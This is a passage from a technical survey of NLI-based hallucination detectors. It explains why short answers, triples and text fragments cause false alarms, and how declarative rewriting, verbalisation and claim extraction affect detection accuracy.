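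The entailment-only formula is still in use. *HalluScan* (2026) splits a response into claims, takes P(entailment) for each and subtracts the average from 1. If a response has three claims at 0.95 and one bare phrase at 0.06, the average is about 0.73 and the score is about 0.27, which is below a flagging threshold of 0.5. If the phrase is the whole response, the score is 0.94. Short answers are therefore especially likely to be flagged, because they have no other claims to raise the average. *HalluScan* reduces this risk by having a language model rewrite the response as self-contained statements before the check.

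The arithmetic is correct, but it is not known whether it explains the published errors. Faujdar and Kadvani used 1 − P(entailment) and did not report the separate probabilities for "Queen Margrethe II" or "two", so the classifier may have judged them neutral or contradictory, or been undecided. Glover and colleagues compared the two formulas, but on summary sentences, where plain entailment worked better. A developer can find out what happens in a particular detector by printing all three probabilities for the short answers it rejects.

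### Short hypotheses and shared words favour acceptance

Shortening a claim by removing detail usually makes it easier to support. For example, evidence that the queen opened the gallery in 1998 also entails that she opened the gallery. The SNLI annotators seem to have relied on this. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports that 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis had nine. About half of the hypotheses with five tokens or fewer were entailments, although entailments make up a third of the corpus.

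A classifier can learn such patterns instead of comparing the two texts. When Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MultiNLI pairs, compared with roughly 35% for always choosing the most common label. Length was one of several clues, and a weaker one in MultiNLI than in SNLI. If an NLI classifier has learned anything from length, it should lean towards labelling short hypotheses as entailed.

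Hypothesis length does not predict the label in every NLI dataset. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) examines MedNLI, in which physicians wrote statements about patients' clinical notes. The median hypothesis had five tokens for every label, and the means ranged from 5.2 to 5.6, so short hypotheses in MedNLI are no more likely to be neutral than long ones.

Shared words are an even stronger sign of entailment. In SNLI, the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs and 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is entailed about 96% of the time. McCoy and colleagues counted similar cases in MultiNLI for three shortcuts that a classifier might learn. Each row of the table includes the cases in the rows below it.

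| Shortcut: predict entailment if the hypothesis ... | Pairs where this is right | Pairs where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 |

To test whether classifiers had learned these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set in which the shortcuts give the right answer half of the time. One pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". All four networks, including BERT, almost always predicted entailment. When the correct label was non-entailment, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases.

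A name copied from the evidence meets all three conditions in the table. For example, the words in "Queen Margrethe II" all come from the passage, appear consecutively there, and form a complete noun phrase. If classifiers apply the shortcuts to phrases, they should accept nearly every name that occurs in the evidence, whether or not it answers the question. The incomplete triples that De Santis and colleagues' classifier accepted, such as "Bar is at", fit this prediction.

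It is uncertain whether the shortcuts carry over to phrases. Every hypothesis in HANS is a full sentence, and the pairs in the first row of the table make up only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training set. HANS also predates the DeBERTa classifiers now in common use. Gururangan and colleagues observed that annotators often wrote entailed hypotheses by making the premise vaguer, replacing exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and "dog" with "animal". Short answers that give an exact number or a full name look less like these entailments, so classifiers may instead give them lower scores, though nobody has tested this.

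Words shared by the answer and the evidence could still explain why false alarms were not more common. Faujdar and Kadvani's detector accepted about nine in ten correct answers, most of them presumably short. If overlap helped, the false alarms should be concentrated among answers whose words do not appear in the evidence, such as "two" when a passage names two people but never gives the number. Sorting the rejected answers by whether the evidence contains their exact words would test this without new labels.

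## Rewriting a short answer as a full sentence

Before the entailment check, declarative rewriting combines a question and its short answer into one statement, such as "Queen Margrethe II opened the gallery". This doesn't change the classifier, but the rewriting step can distort the answer, and the new sentence may include details the evidence doesn't support even when the answer is right.

### From question and answer to statement

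Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, developed the method to produce training data for NLI. One of their examples is the question "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's". The conversion takes four steps:

1. Find the question word and the verb it belongs to. "Where" belongs to "go", not to "buy".
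2. Restore the word order of a statement. The helper verb "does" disappears and "go" takes over its ending: "Jim goes to buy groceries".
3. Insert the answer after the verb from step 1: "Jim goes Trader Joe's to buy groceries".
4. Add the small words that are still missing: "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries".

"Who" questions are the easiest to rewrite, because the answer usually replaces the question word. "Which" questions are the hardest, because the rewriter has to decide how much of the question phrase to keep. For example, if the question is "Which math professor left the party at midnight?" and the answer is "Jill", the sentence "Jill left the party at midnight" drops the claim that Jill is a math professor.

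### Rules, trained models and prompts

Demszky and colleagues first wrote a rule-based program that used a parser to find the question word and the verbs. Parser errors caused about 10% of the program's mistakes. Prepositions and articles were harder to handle because English has no simple rule for them. For example, people say "Sam works at WHO" but "Sam works at the UN".

They then collected about 100,000 declarative sentences from crowd workers and trained a neural network to produce such a sentence from a question and its answer. About 95% of the training examples came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often each system's output exactly matched a sentence written by a person.

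| Source of the questions | Rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MovieQA (film plots) | 38% | 44% |
| NewsQA (news) | 49% | 49% |
| QAMR (single sentences) | 54% | 57% |
| RACE (English exams) | 30% | 44% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 45% | 53% |

Exact matching is a harsh test because a question and answer often have several good rewrites. Crowd workers also rated completeness on a five-point scale, where 4 meant that a word or two was missing but the meaning was intact. The human sentences scored 4.8, and both systems scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower.

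The rules and the network make different mistakes. For "When was Madonna born?", the rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", while the network correctly chose "on". But the network could replace words that the rules would copy. For "When did Johnson crash into the wall?", it wrote that Johnson "shot into the wall". The network did better than the rules when the question and answer together had fewer than 20 tokens, and worse when they had more than 30.

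A developer can now have a language model do the rewriting. For *HalluMix*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) used one to turn single-word answers into sentences such as "The car is red", so that detectors would not need the question. They give no error rate for this step.

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of such rewrites. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, write a statement for every answer option, right or wrong, in ten multiple-choice datasets. They told it to keep as much of the original wording as possible and add no commentary. Two other language models then compared the statements for a sample of 900 items with the original questions and answers, and each judged that 99% of the statements kept the original meaning. In 95% of the items, the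 statements for the different options followed the same template.

No person checked the statements behind the 99% figure, and Bondielli and colleagues had already discarded every question for which the model returned too many or too few statements. The two judges agreed on 98% of their verdicts. If each rejected about 1% of the statements, they rejected mostly different ones, so it is unclear which rewrites were faulty.

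These figures do not show whether prompting is better than a trained rewriter, because the two studies used different questions and measures. Prompting adds a language model call for every answer, so it loses some of the speed and low cost of a small classifier.

### How well detection works after rewriting

The main early test is *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, by Chen, Choi and Durrett. They trained T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter text-generating network, mostly on Demszky and colleagues' examples, and used it to rewrite each question and answer as a hypothesis. A second network decontextualised the sentence containing the answer, rewriting it so that a reader could understand it without the rest of the document. An NLI classifier trained on MultiNLI then judged whether this rewritten sentence entailed the hypothesis.

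One test of this method used SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer. The test used reference answers for the answerable questions and a question-answering model's answers for the unanswerable ones. The classifier accepted 82.5% of the correct answers and rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions, for a balanced accuracy of 80.5%.

The question can supply details that a classifier needs to check a short answer. In one example, the evidence describes Dyrrachium as an important naval base of the Adriatic that "fell again to Byzantine hands". For "What naval base fell to the Normans?", the question-answering model proposed "Dyrrachium". A classifier given only that name might well have accepted it, because it appears in the evidence. The rewritten hypothesis was "The naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans", and the classifier rejected it.

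The 17.5% is higher than the false alarm rate of about 9% for Faujdar and Kadvani's detector on HaluEval without rewriting, but rewriting may not be the cause. Faujdar and Kadvani tuned their threshold on data in which nearly all short answers are correct, whereas Chen, Choi and Durrett used the classifier's labels unchanged. The classifier also got about one in ten pairs wrong on MultiNLI itself, so some errors were likely however good the rewriting was.

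To measure the effect of rewriting, Chen, Choi and Durrett ran the classifier again with the original question and answer joined as the hypothesis, such as "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place? Ted Danson". They ranked the answers by entailment probability and measured the accuracy of the top-ranked ones, which was lower without rewriting on all five of their datasets. This is good evidence that a statement works better than a question followed by an answer. But they did not test the answer alone, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms would be removed by rewriting bare phrases.

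### Where the remaining errors come from

Chen, Choi and Durrett also read 300 errors, 100 from each of three datasets. In Natural Questions, 77 of the 100 were right answers that the classifier had rejected. In TriviaQA there were 74 such cases, and in SQuAD 2.0 there were 69. The rewriter caused only three, two and two errors respectively. Added up across the datasets, the causes were as follows:

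| Cause | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misjudged the pair | 109 | 26 |
| The evidence did not support the answer | 67 | 0 |
| The support was elsewhere in the document | 31 | 0 |
| Faulty decontextualisation | 11 | 0 |
| Faulty rewriting of the question and answer | 2 | 5 |
| The "wrong" answer was an acceptable variant | 0 | 23 |
| The reference answer was wrong or incomplete | 0 | 26 |
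| Total | 220 | 80 |

"Right" and "wrong" here describe whether an answer agrees with the dataset's reference answer, not whether the evidence supports it. In 67 of the 220 rejections, the answer was right but the evidence did not establish it, so a hallucination detector should flag it. In another 31, the pipeline selected a sentence that lacked the necessary information. For "Who sang It Must Have Been Love?", it used a sentence introducing Roxette as a Swedish pop duo, but the song title appeared later in the document.

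Half of the rejections were plain mistakes by the classifier, even though every hypothesis was supposed to be a full sentence. In one case, the evidence was that "towns grew and farmland was cultivated" along a new railway in Florida, and the classifier rejected a hypothesis that gave this as the result of developing the state's railways. Changing a phrase into a sentence does not correct such mistakes, which account for 56 of the 69 rejections on SQuAD 2.0.

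The analysed errors come from a version of the classifier retrained on converted question-answer pairs, so they do not show what caused the original classifier's 17.5% false alarm rate. The rewriter caused few of these errors, but the analysis does not measure how many it prevented.

Numerical answers may remain difficult after rewriting. Emery and colleagues tested HHEM-2.1-Open, a small checker that receives only the evidence and the response. It was 81.8% accurate on answers from SQuAD 2.0 but 47.8% accurate, about the level of guessing, on answers from DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic. Emery and colleagues do not say which datasets' answers they expanded into sentences, but DROP was probably among them because many of its answers are one-word numbers. Even if the hypothesis is "Two people attended" instead of "two", the checker may have to count names in the evidence.

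### What the question adds to the claim

Questions usually presuppose something. For example, "Who plays the bad guy in The Good Place?" presupposes that this television series has a bad guy. When a rewriter combines the question with the answer "Ted Danson", it produces the hypothesis "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place", which contains the same presupposition.

In Chen, Choi and Durrett's example, the evidence says that a woman wakes up in the afterlife and that Michael, played by Danson, introduces her to a "Heaven-like utopia he designed". Checking the hypothesis piece by piece gives:

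- Ted Danson acts in The Good Place: supported.
- The series has a bad guy: not stated.
- Danson's character is the bad guy: not stated.

The answer is correct, but the classifier was right to reject the sentence because the evidence never mentions a bad guy. Any other name would have failed too. To separate this case from an ordinary wrong answer, a developer could also check "Someone plays the bad guy in The Good Place". If that fails too, the evidence does not support the question's assumption, and replacing the answer will not help.

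Whether to show users such a flag depends on the application. A quiz program may reasonably take the question as given and check only the name. In a medical or legal system, the missing link may be what the user needs to know. In the TriviaQA sample, the evidence did not fully support 42 of the 74 rejected right answers, compared with two of 69 in SQuAD 2.0. People who wrote questions for SQuAD 2.0 had the passage in front of them, whereas the TriviaQA evidence came from a later search.

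People's judgements also differ somewhat from the answer key. Demszky and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 2,000 rewritten answers to questions about films, half of them correct. Given the plot summary, the workers rated more than 90% of the sentences made from correct answers as more likely true than false, but only about 80% of those made from incorrect answers as unlikely to be true. A developer who tests a detector against an answer key should therefore expect some disagreement even from a perfect classifier.

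### When the rewriter loses the answer

Rewriting errors were rare in Chen, Choi and Durrett's sample, but five of the seven led the classifier to accept a wrong answer. This can happen when the answer is of the wrong type. For "How old is the vice president of the United States?", a question-answering model returned "Mike Pence", and the rewriter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". That sentence doesn't give his age, but evidence from his time in office would support it. Chen, Choi and Durrett suggest checking the question's presuppositions during rewriting to reduce such errors.

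The rewriter can also leave the answer out. One long question stated that Theodore Roosevelt had formed the Progressive Party, then asked "What was the party also known as?" The rewriter copied only the opening statement. The classifier would then give right and wrong answers to this question the same label.

Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, found that their rewriters often dropped the answer when the question was long or grammatically complex, whatever the size of the network. Forcing the network to include the answer often produced ungrammatical or meaningless sentences. They eventually counted how many of the answer's tokens appeared in the rewritten sentence and appended the whole answer if fewer than half did.

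The rule is crude, and the paper does not report how often it worked. The program appends the answer only if, counting whole words, fewer than half of the answer appears in the copied statement. Roosevelt's party was also known as the Bull Moose Party. If the answer is "Bull Moose Party", only "Party" appears in the statement, so the program appends the answer. If the answer is "the Bull Moose Party", both "the" and "Party" appear, which is half the words, so the program does nothing. The rule would not catch the Mike Pence error either, because both words of the answer are in the sentence. Ignoring words that already appear in the question would fix the Roosevelt case but not the Pence one.

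Fortier-Dubois and Rosati also found that the contradiction probability was useful for rewritten answers. When they ranked answers from seven datasets and kept the top half, ranking by least contradiction gave an average F1 of 66.4, compared with 65.3 for ranking by most entailment. A developer who rewrites answers therefore has reason to test both probabilities, even if the contradiction probability was uninformative for bare names.

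### When a language model corrects the answer

A language model that rewrites answers may also correct them, because it may know the right answer or be able to look it up. Suppose the evidence says that a museum opened in 1887 and moved in 1931, and a system answers "When did the museum open?" with "1931". If the rewriter also sees the evidence, it might write "The museum opened in 1887". The detector would accept that sentence, and the user would still receive the wrong date. If the evidence is out of date, a rewriter that updates an answer from memory could instead turn a supported claim into an unsupported one.

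No published study appears to measure how often this happens when a model rewrites short answers for a detector. The work of Bondielli and colleagues suggests that it can be rare. Their questions had 5.35 options on average, so about four in five options were wrong, yet the judges found almost no changes of meaning. But they told the model that some options were incorrect and gave it all the options together, whereas a detector's rewriter normally gets one answer and no such warning.

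Models correct false claims much more often in other writing tasks. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put 300 false claims into routine requests, such as a request for a short passage for a thesis. Silently fixing or omitting a claim counted as correcting it, but the count was strict: the model had to avoid stating the claim as fact in up to ten versions of the request. Depending on the model, 10% to 80% of the claims counted as corrected. In a related test of six models, the share of responses that neither repeated the false claim as fact nor hedged it ranged from 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

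Chen, Lin and colleagues regard these corrections as desirable, but a rewriter has to reproduce the error. Their results suggest that whether a model does so depends strongly on the wording of the prompt. With only a length limit, GPT-5.1 stated 10% of the false claims as fact. The share rose to 90% when the prompt also told it to state the claim as fact without caveats, and fell to 38% when the prompt told it to ignore its safety guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the no-caveats instruction in only 55% of cases, so a developer cannot rely on the prompt alone.

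Rewriters may also add material. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote patients' accounts of their symptoms in clinical language and added details that clinical summaries normally contain. Of the values they invented, 12% matched the exam case on which the account was based, which suggests that the models had memorized some of the cases. These texts were far longer than a question and a short answer, so the rate of additions may differ for short answers.

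The simplest way to keep a rewriter from adding facts from the passage is to withhold the passage. Demszky and colleagues showed their crowd workers only the question and answer. But a language model can still add facts it learned in training.

A stronger safeguard is to withhold the answer as well. The model receives only the question and writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The museum opened in ANSWER", which a program then fills. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) uses a similar placeholder to produce matching true and false claims, though there the model sees both answers and makes the substitutions itself. When a program inserts the answer, the model cannot correct it. An answer of the wrong type also stays in the sentence for the classifier to judge, even if the result is absurd, as in "The vice president of the United States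 is Mike Pence years old". The completed sentence occasionally has the wrong preposition or article.

If the model must be given the answer, a program can check that the sentence contains the answer word for word and that all its other content words come from the question, allowing for changes such as "go" to "goes". The table shows which errors each method should deal with.

| Rewriting error | Answer must appear word for word | Other words must come from the question | Program fills a gap |
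|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is missing | Caught | Not caught | Prevented |
| "1931" becomes "1887" | Caught | Caught | Prevented |
| "How old" is answered with a name | Not caught | Not caught | Prevented if the gap calls for an age |
| "Crashed" becomes "shot" | Not caught | Caught | Not prevented |
| The model adds a detail | Not caught | Caught if it uses new words | Not prevented |

The second check also applies to sentences with a gap, and the two checks together cover every row. An option that takes more compute is to ask another language model whether the sentence gives the same answer to the question. Bondielli and colleagues prompt that model to ignore outside knowledge, so that it compares meanings instead of checking facts. When a rewrite fails a check, the detector should try again or report that it could not check the answer, because flagging the answer as unsupported would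 turn a rewriting error into a false alarm.

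## Checking names, triples and text fragments that answer no question

Declarative rewriting works because the question supplies the rest of the sentence. A list item, table cell or name extracted from a document by a program answers no question, so its predicate (what is claimed about the name or number) has to come from somewhere else, usually close by. The examples in this table are invented.

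| Item to check | Where the rest of the claim is | Full claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" in a list | The list heading, "Branches of the museum" | The museum has a branch in Oslo. |
| "1887" in a table cell | The row name, "City Museum", and the column name, "Opened" | The City Museum opened in 1887. |
| "Anna Berg", extracted from a document | The field name, "founder" | Anna Berg founded the museum. |
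| (museum, movedIn, 1931) | The triple's own relation | The museum moved in 1931. |
| "building in 1931", cut from an answer | The sentence around it | The museum moved to its present building in 1931. |

For lists, tables and named fields, a developer can write one template per heading, column or field and have a program insert the items. The template has to keep everything in the heading that affects the meaning. If the heading is "Branches that closed before 2020", the template "The museum has a branch in ITEM" means nearly the opposite. In a column called "Visitors (thousands)", 40 means 40,000. Checking items one by one cannot show that a list is complete. If the evidence names three branches and the list gives two of them, both items pass.

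Some extracted names are not assigned to a field. If a program lists the people a document mentions, the only claim to check is that the document mentions them. A text search can check that more reliably than an entailment classifier.

### Turning triples into sentences

A triple already contains a relation, but often in a form such as "isUnfamiliar", which is unlike the sentences in NLI training data. Verbalisation turns the triple into a sentence. De Santis and colleagues did this with five fixed rules:

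| Rule | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Split joined words | isUnfamiliar | "is unfamiliar" |
| Replace certain relations | hasAttribute | "has" |
| Leave a missing part blank | (teammates, communicate, no object) | "Teammates communicate" |
| Write out a triple inside a triple | (husband, questions, (wife, loves, husband)) | "Husband questions that wife loves husband" |
| Drop a repeated subject after certain verbs | (teammates, want, (teammates, communicate, no object)) | "Teammates want to communicate" |

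They chose fixed rules over a language model so that the same triple would always produce the same sentence, and they accepted that some of the wording would be clumsy.

The last row shows a good conversion. The inner triple has no object, so it becomes "teammates communicate". The inner and outer triples have the same subject and "want" is on the program's list, so the program drops the second "teammates" and joins the parts with "to". The result is a complete statement that evidence can support or fail to support.

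The same rules turn (bar, isAt, no object) into "Bar is at", the broken hypothesis that the classifier accepted because its words matched the premise. Leaving the object blank is fine after "communicate" but not after "is at". A program could catch many such cases by rejecting triples that have no object and a relation ending in a preposition. The rule for "hasAttribute" is also risky, because it would turn (phone, hasAttribute, valuable), an example in the extraction prompt that describes a valuable phone, into "Phone has valuable".

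Extracting triples from a text can lose information before the triples are verbalised. De Santis and colleagues prompted a language model to extract triples in the present tense and leave out times. "The bracelet belonged to Jill" therefore becomes "Bracelet belongs to Jill", which does not follow from the original, since Jill may have sold it. A classifier that rejects the new sentence is right about that sentence but raises a false alarm about the original text.

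Something similar may have happened with a sentence about Jesse helping Skylar study, which begins "Even though she had homework to do". The annotators judged that the sentence explicitly states the triple (Jesse, hasToDo, homework), but the classifier gave a high probability of contradiction. De Santis and colleagues attribute the error to the words "even though" and a possible confusion between having homework and doing it. The change from "had" to "has" may also have contributed, and scoring the triple again in the past tense would test this.

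Extraction can also drop the source of a claim. In another context, Robin says she loves Kai's outfit because she knows that Kai wants her to like it. A nested triple could keep the word "says", but one hypothesis was just "Robin loves outfit". The annotators labelled this hypothesis as wrong, but the classifier accepted it.

A language model that extracts triples can also change the relation. *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a sentence about the band A Flock of Seagulls originally performing "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983, but one of the extracted triples gives 1983 as the year the song was *released*. On the paper's benchmark of responses from seven language models, checking triples still scored 4 to 9 points higher than checking whole responses, sentences or shorter free-text claims. Those units often contain several facts,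 so the gain does not show that a triple is easier to check than a full sentence stating the same single fact.

### Tracing a failed triple back to its words

Once a triple fails, a user needs to know which words of the output to distrust. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *Enoki*, solve this by tying each part of a triple to its position in the original sentence. Their system works in three steps:

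1. An extractor turns each sentence into triples. It can be a large language model, a small encoder network or a set of rules.
2. An NLI model checks each triple against the evidence.
3. The system highlights the words that belong to the failed triples. No second model has to match claims with text.

In an example from the documentation of the small extractor, s-nlp's *Enoki OpenIE Encoder*, the model takes "Apple acquired Beats Electronics for $3 billion in 2014" and returns (Apple, acquired, Beats Electronics) with a confidence of 0.969 and (Apple, acquired for, $3 billion) with 0.934. If the first triple passes and the second fails, the price is probably wrong.

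Neither triple contains the year, so a wrong year would never reach the NLI model and the detector would miss it. The example keeps only triples with a confidence of at least 0.7. A lower limit might recover the year, but it would also let in more doubtful triples. The second triple also omits what Apple bought. If a program joined its parts, the resulting text, "Apple acquired for $3 billion", could mean that someone bought Apple. The extractor processes one sentence at a time, so it cannot resolve what "it" refers to in "It paid $3 billion".

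Rykov and colleagues report that the system is competitive with strong claim-level detectors, uses fewer resources, and is better at locating unsupported spans and entities.

### Marking a name inside its sentence

Another method is to check a name within its sentence. Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, first ask a language model whether the source entails the whole sentence. If the model judges that it does, an entity recogniser finds the names, numbers and similar items. The language model then judges one marked item at a time, using the rest of the sentence as context. One unsupported item is enough to flag the sentence.

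This method, CoNLI, keeps the whole predicate and adds no words, but it depends on a model that can follow the instruction to judge only the marked item. An ordinary NLI classifier isn't trained to do that. It would judge the whole sentence, so a correct name could be flagged as a hallucination because the date next to it is wrong.

With GPT-4, adding the entity check raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.02 on each of three datasets. One of these was a balanced sample of 4,170 answers from HaluEval, which Lei and colleagues checked against the passage without the question. The F1 scores they report for correct and invented answers are enough to work out the approximate error rates:

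| What GPT-4 checked | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 6% | 28% |
| Marked entities only | 2% | 42% |
| The whole answer, then marked entities | 6% | 25% |

The combined method checks entities only in answers that have already passed, so it can catch more errors but cannot reverse a false alarm. It also helps little with a bare name, because no sentence surrounds the marked entity. Even so, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only about 6% of the correct answers, most of which are short, without seeing the questions. Large language models may therefore be less likely to reject bare phrases than one would expect from how NLI classifiers are trained, although accepting any name that appears in the passage would produce the same low rate.

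### One question for each relation

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, supply the missing question themselves. Their method, QASemConsistency, follows a tradition in linguistics that treats a sentence as a description of events. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes:

∃e (Buying(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Theme(e, Book) ∧ Time(e, Yesterday))

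In words, there was an event *e*, it was a purchase, Mary made it, the thing she bought was a book, and it happened yesterday. A trained parser writes each of the last three parts as a question and an answer:

- Agent: Who bought something? Mary.
- Theme: What did someone buy? A book.
- Time: When did someone buy something? Yesterday.

The vague words "someone" and "something" keep an error in one part from affecting the others. In one example, a summary says that a man died of measles, but the article does not establish the cause of death. The pair "Who died? A man" passes, and only the pair about how he died fails. Human annotators judged 3,098 question-answer pairs, and for 27% of the predicates they found only some of the pairs supported.

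Vague pairs can also hide an error. Suppose the evidence says that Mary bought a pen and John bought a book. "Mary bought a book" is then wrong, but both of its pairs pass because Mary bought something and someone bought a book. The shared *e* in the formula links Mary to the book, and checking the pairs separately loses that link. The parser also makes errors: on two test sets, its F1 for finding the right pairs was 76 for verbs and 72 for nouns that describe events.

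Cattan and colleagues gave entailment models the reference text as the premise and the joined question and answer as the hypothesis. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every entailment model and asked language models for a yes or no. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent on the test half of the annotated pairs.

| Checker | News summaries | Biographies | Answers from search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
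| TRUE (NLI, 11 billion parameters) | 61.4 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| TrueTeacher (NLI, 11 billion) | 68.9 | 71.7 | 57.8 |
| MiniCheck (NLI, 770 million) | 70.4 | 78.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B (language model) | 70.0 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 75.7 | 82.4 | 79.2 |

The smallest checker did best among the entailment models and was close to Gemma, a language model 12 times its size. TrueTeacher scored low on search answers mostly because of the threshold. Its AUROC there was 0.805, so it ranked the pairs fairly well, but 0.5 was the wrong cutoff.

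When Cattan and colleagues turned the question-answer pairs into declarative statements such as "John ate something", Gemma's balanced accuracy fell by 6.3, 3.3 and 3.7 points on the three sets. They suggest that a question and answer show more clearly which part is the predicate and which is the argument, and that question words such as "where" add information. But a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the statements, and the paper gives no error rate for them, so bad rewrites could account for some of the loss. Chen, Choi and Durrett found the opposite with a classifier trained on NLI data. The better form may depend on the checker, and a developer can easily test both.

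### Sliding windows

Some detectors create fragments by cutting up complete sentences. Heerema, Krooneman and colleagues (2025) did this in *RaggedyFive at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, an entry in a competition on locating hallucinated words. They passed every run of three tokens (here, words or punctuation marks) to an NLI classifier as a separate hypothesis. The premise was an answer that another system had generated from Wikipedia. They flagged a run if its probability of contradiction was at least 0.1 and higher than its probability of entailment. Each token's score was the share of the runs containing it that they flagged.

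Their example, "The Elysiphale order contains 5 genera.", has seven tokens and therefore five windows. The published scores imply these verdicts:

| Window | Flagged |
|---|---|
| The Elysiphale order | No |
| Elysiphale order contains | No |
| order contains 5 | Yes |
| contains 5 genera | Yes |
| 5 genera . | Yes |

The number 5 is in three windows, all flagged, so it scores 1.0, which agrees with the human annotation. "Contains" scores 0.67 because two of its three windows also include the 5 and are flagged, although no annotator marked that word. The full stop scores 1.0 because the only window it is in is flagged. Heerema and colleagues note that the method is prone to false alarms at the ends of a text, where a token's score depends on a single window.

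On the English test set, the system's predicted spans had an average intersection over union of 0.315 with the annotated spans. This measure is the number of characters shared by both sets of spans divided by the number in at least one of them. Marking every character as hallucinated would have scored higher, at 0.349. The system's scores still carried some information, since their correlation with the annotators' scores was 0.304, while marking everything gives a correlation of zero.

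The fragments are only one possible cause of the weak result. The premises were also sometimes wrong. A question about Chance the Rapper's debut, for example, returned his date of birth. Heerema and colleagues did not test whole sentences as hypotheses, but they did vary the premise. When a language model rewrote the question and retrieved answer as one statement, intersection over union rose from 0.275 to 0.315. Because the system flags text on contradiction, it does not mark fragments classified as neutral. With 1 − P(entailment), these fragments would count as unsupported, and the system would probably have marked far more text.

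### Extracting self-contained claims

A language model can instead turn the whole output into short, complete sentences before the NLI check. In HallDetect, by Oukelmoun and colleagues, this model receives only the response, so it cannot take facts from the source. It is instructed to copy each claim as written, even if the claim looks wrong, and to use no outside knowledge. These precautions are meant to keep the model from correcting an error before the classifier checks it.

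The extractor returns at most four claims per sentence and ten per response, so some claims in a long response may go unchecked. The prompt's instructions also conflict, because they call for standalone sentences but forbid rephrasing, and "She opposed it" cannot become a standalone sentence without new words. Oukelmoun and colleagues name unresolved pronouns as the system's main weakness because they lead to spurious contradictions.

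An NLI classifier compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping chunks of the source. A claim's score *s* is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability. For *n* claims, the score of the response is

1 − (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If any claim scores zero or less, the response gets 1, and the system flags every response at 0.5 or above. A single bare phrase that survives extraction can get the whole response flagged. Suppose two claims score 0.9 and a correct name scores 0.02 because the classifier labels it neutral. The product is 0.0162, its cube root is 0.25, and the response scores 0.75, so the system flags it. In the same situation, *HalluScan*'s average would usually let the response pass.

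HallDetect also tends to over-flag. On news summaries from the QAGS dataset, it caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated summaries, depending on the extractor, while the same classifier caught 52% when given the whole document and summary. HallDetect's precision was lower, at 58% to 64% compared with 83% for the whole-text check. Lei and colleagues count 122 summaries with hallucinations among the 235 in this dataset. If Oukelmoun and colleagues used the same labels, HallDetect flagged roughly 58% to 78% of the faithful summaries, compared with 11% for the whole-text check. HallDetect's F1 was 0.73 to 0.77, and flagging every summary would have given 0.68. On dialogue summaries, more than three in four of its flags were false alarms even in the best case.

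These figures do not show how much of the change came from extracting claims, because HallDetect, unlike the whole-text check, also splits the source into chunks, subtracts the contradiction probability and combines the claims with a strict rule.

Decontextualisation deals with the pronouns. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, make it a separate step. Their model receives the question, the target sentence and two sentences on either side, and then:

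1. decides whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute;
2. rewrites the sentence so that it can stand alone, or reports that this is impossible;
3. notes relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time, negation or who said something;
4. splits the sentence into separate claims.

The third step guards against the kind of loss that produced "Robin loves outfit". The second step is meant to add words, but they may be wrong. If the model replaces "she" with the wrong person's name, a supported claim can become unsupported, or an error can become a true statement about someone else. Magomere and colleagues require each claim to follow from the original sentence. Taken literally, this rules out replacing a pronoun, because "She won" does not entail "Maria won". A practical check has to compare the claim with both the sentence and its context.

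The trained model averaged a macro-F1 of 71.8% across six test settings. The same base model scored 69.8% with the prompt from VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, and 65.5% with the prompt from FActScore, which extracts as many small facts as it can. These tests used a seven-billion-parameter fact-checking model as the checker, so a small NLI classifier might gain more or less.

The FActScore prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per input, and the trained model produced 8.1. In several of the tests, a text counted as supported only if all its claims passed, so each extra claim added a chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, a fully supported text with eight claims has a 34% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸). With 23 claims, the chance is 69%.

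## Giving the checker the question, retraining it, or using another checker

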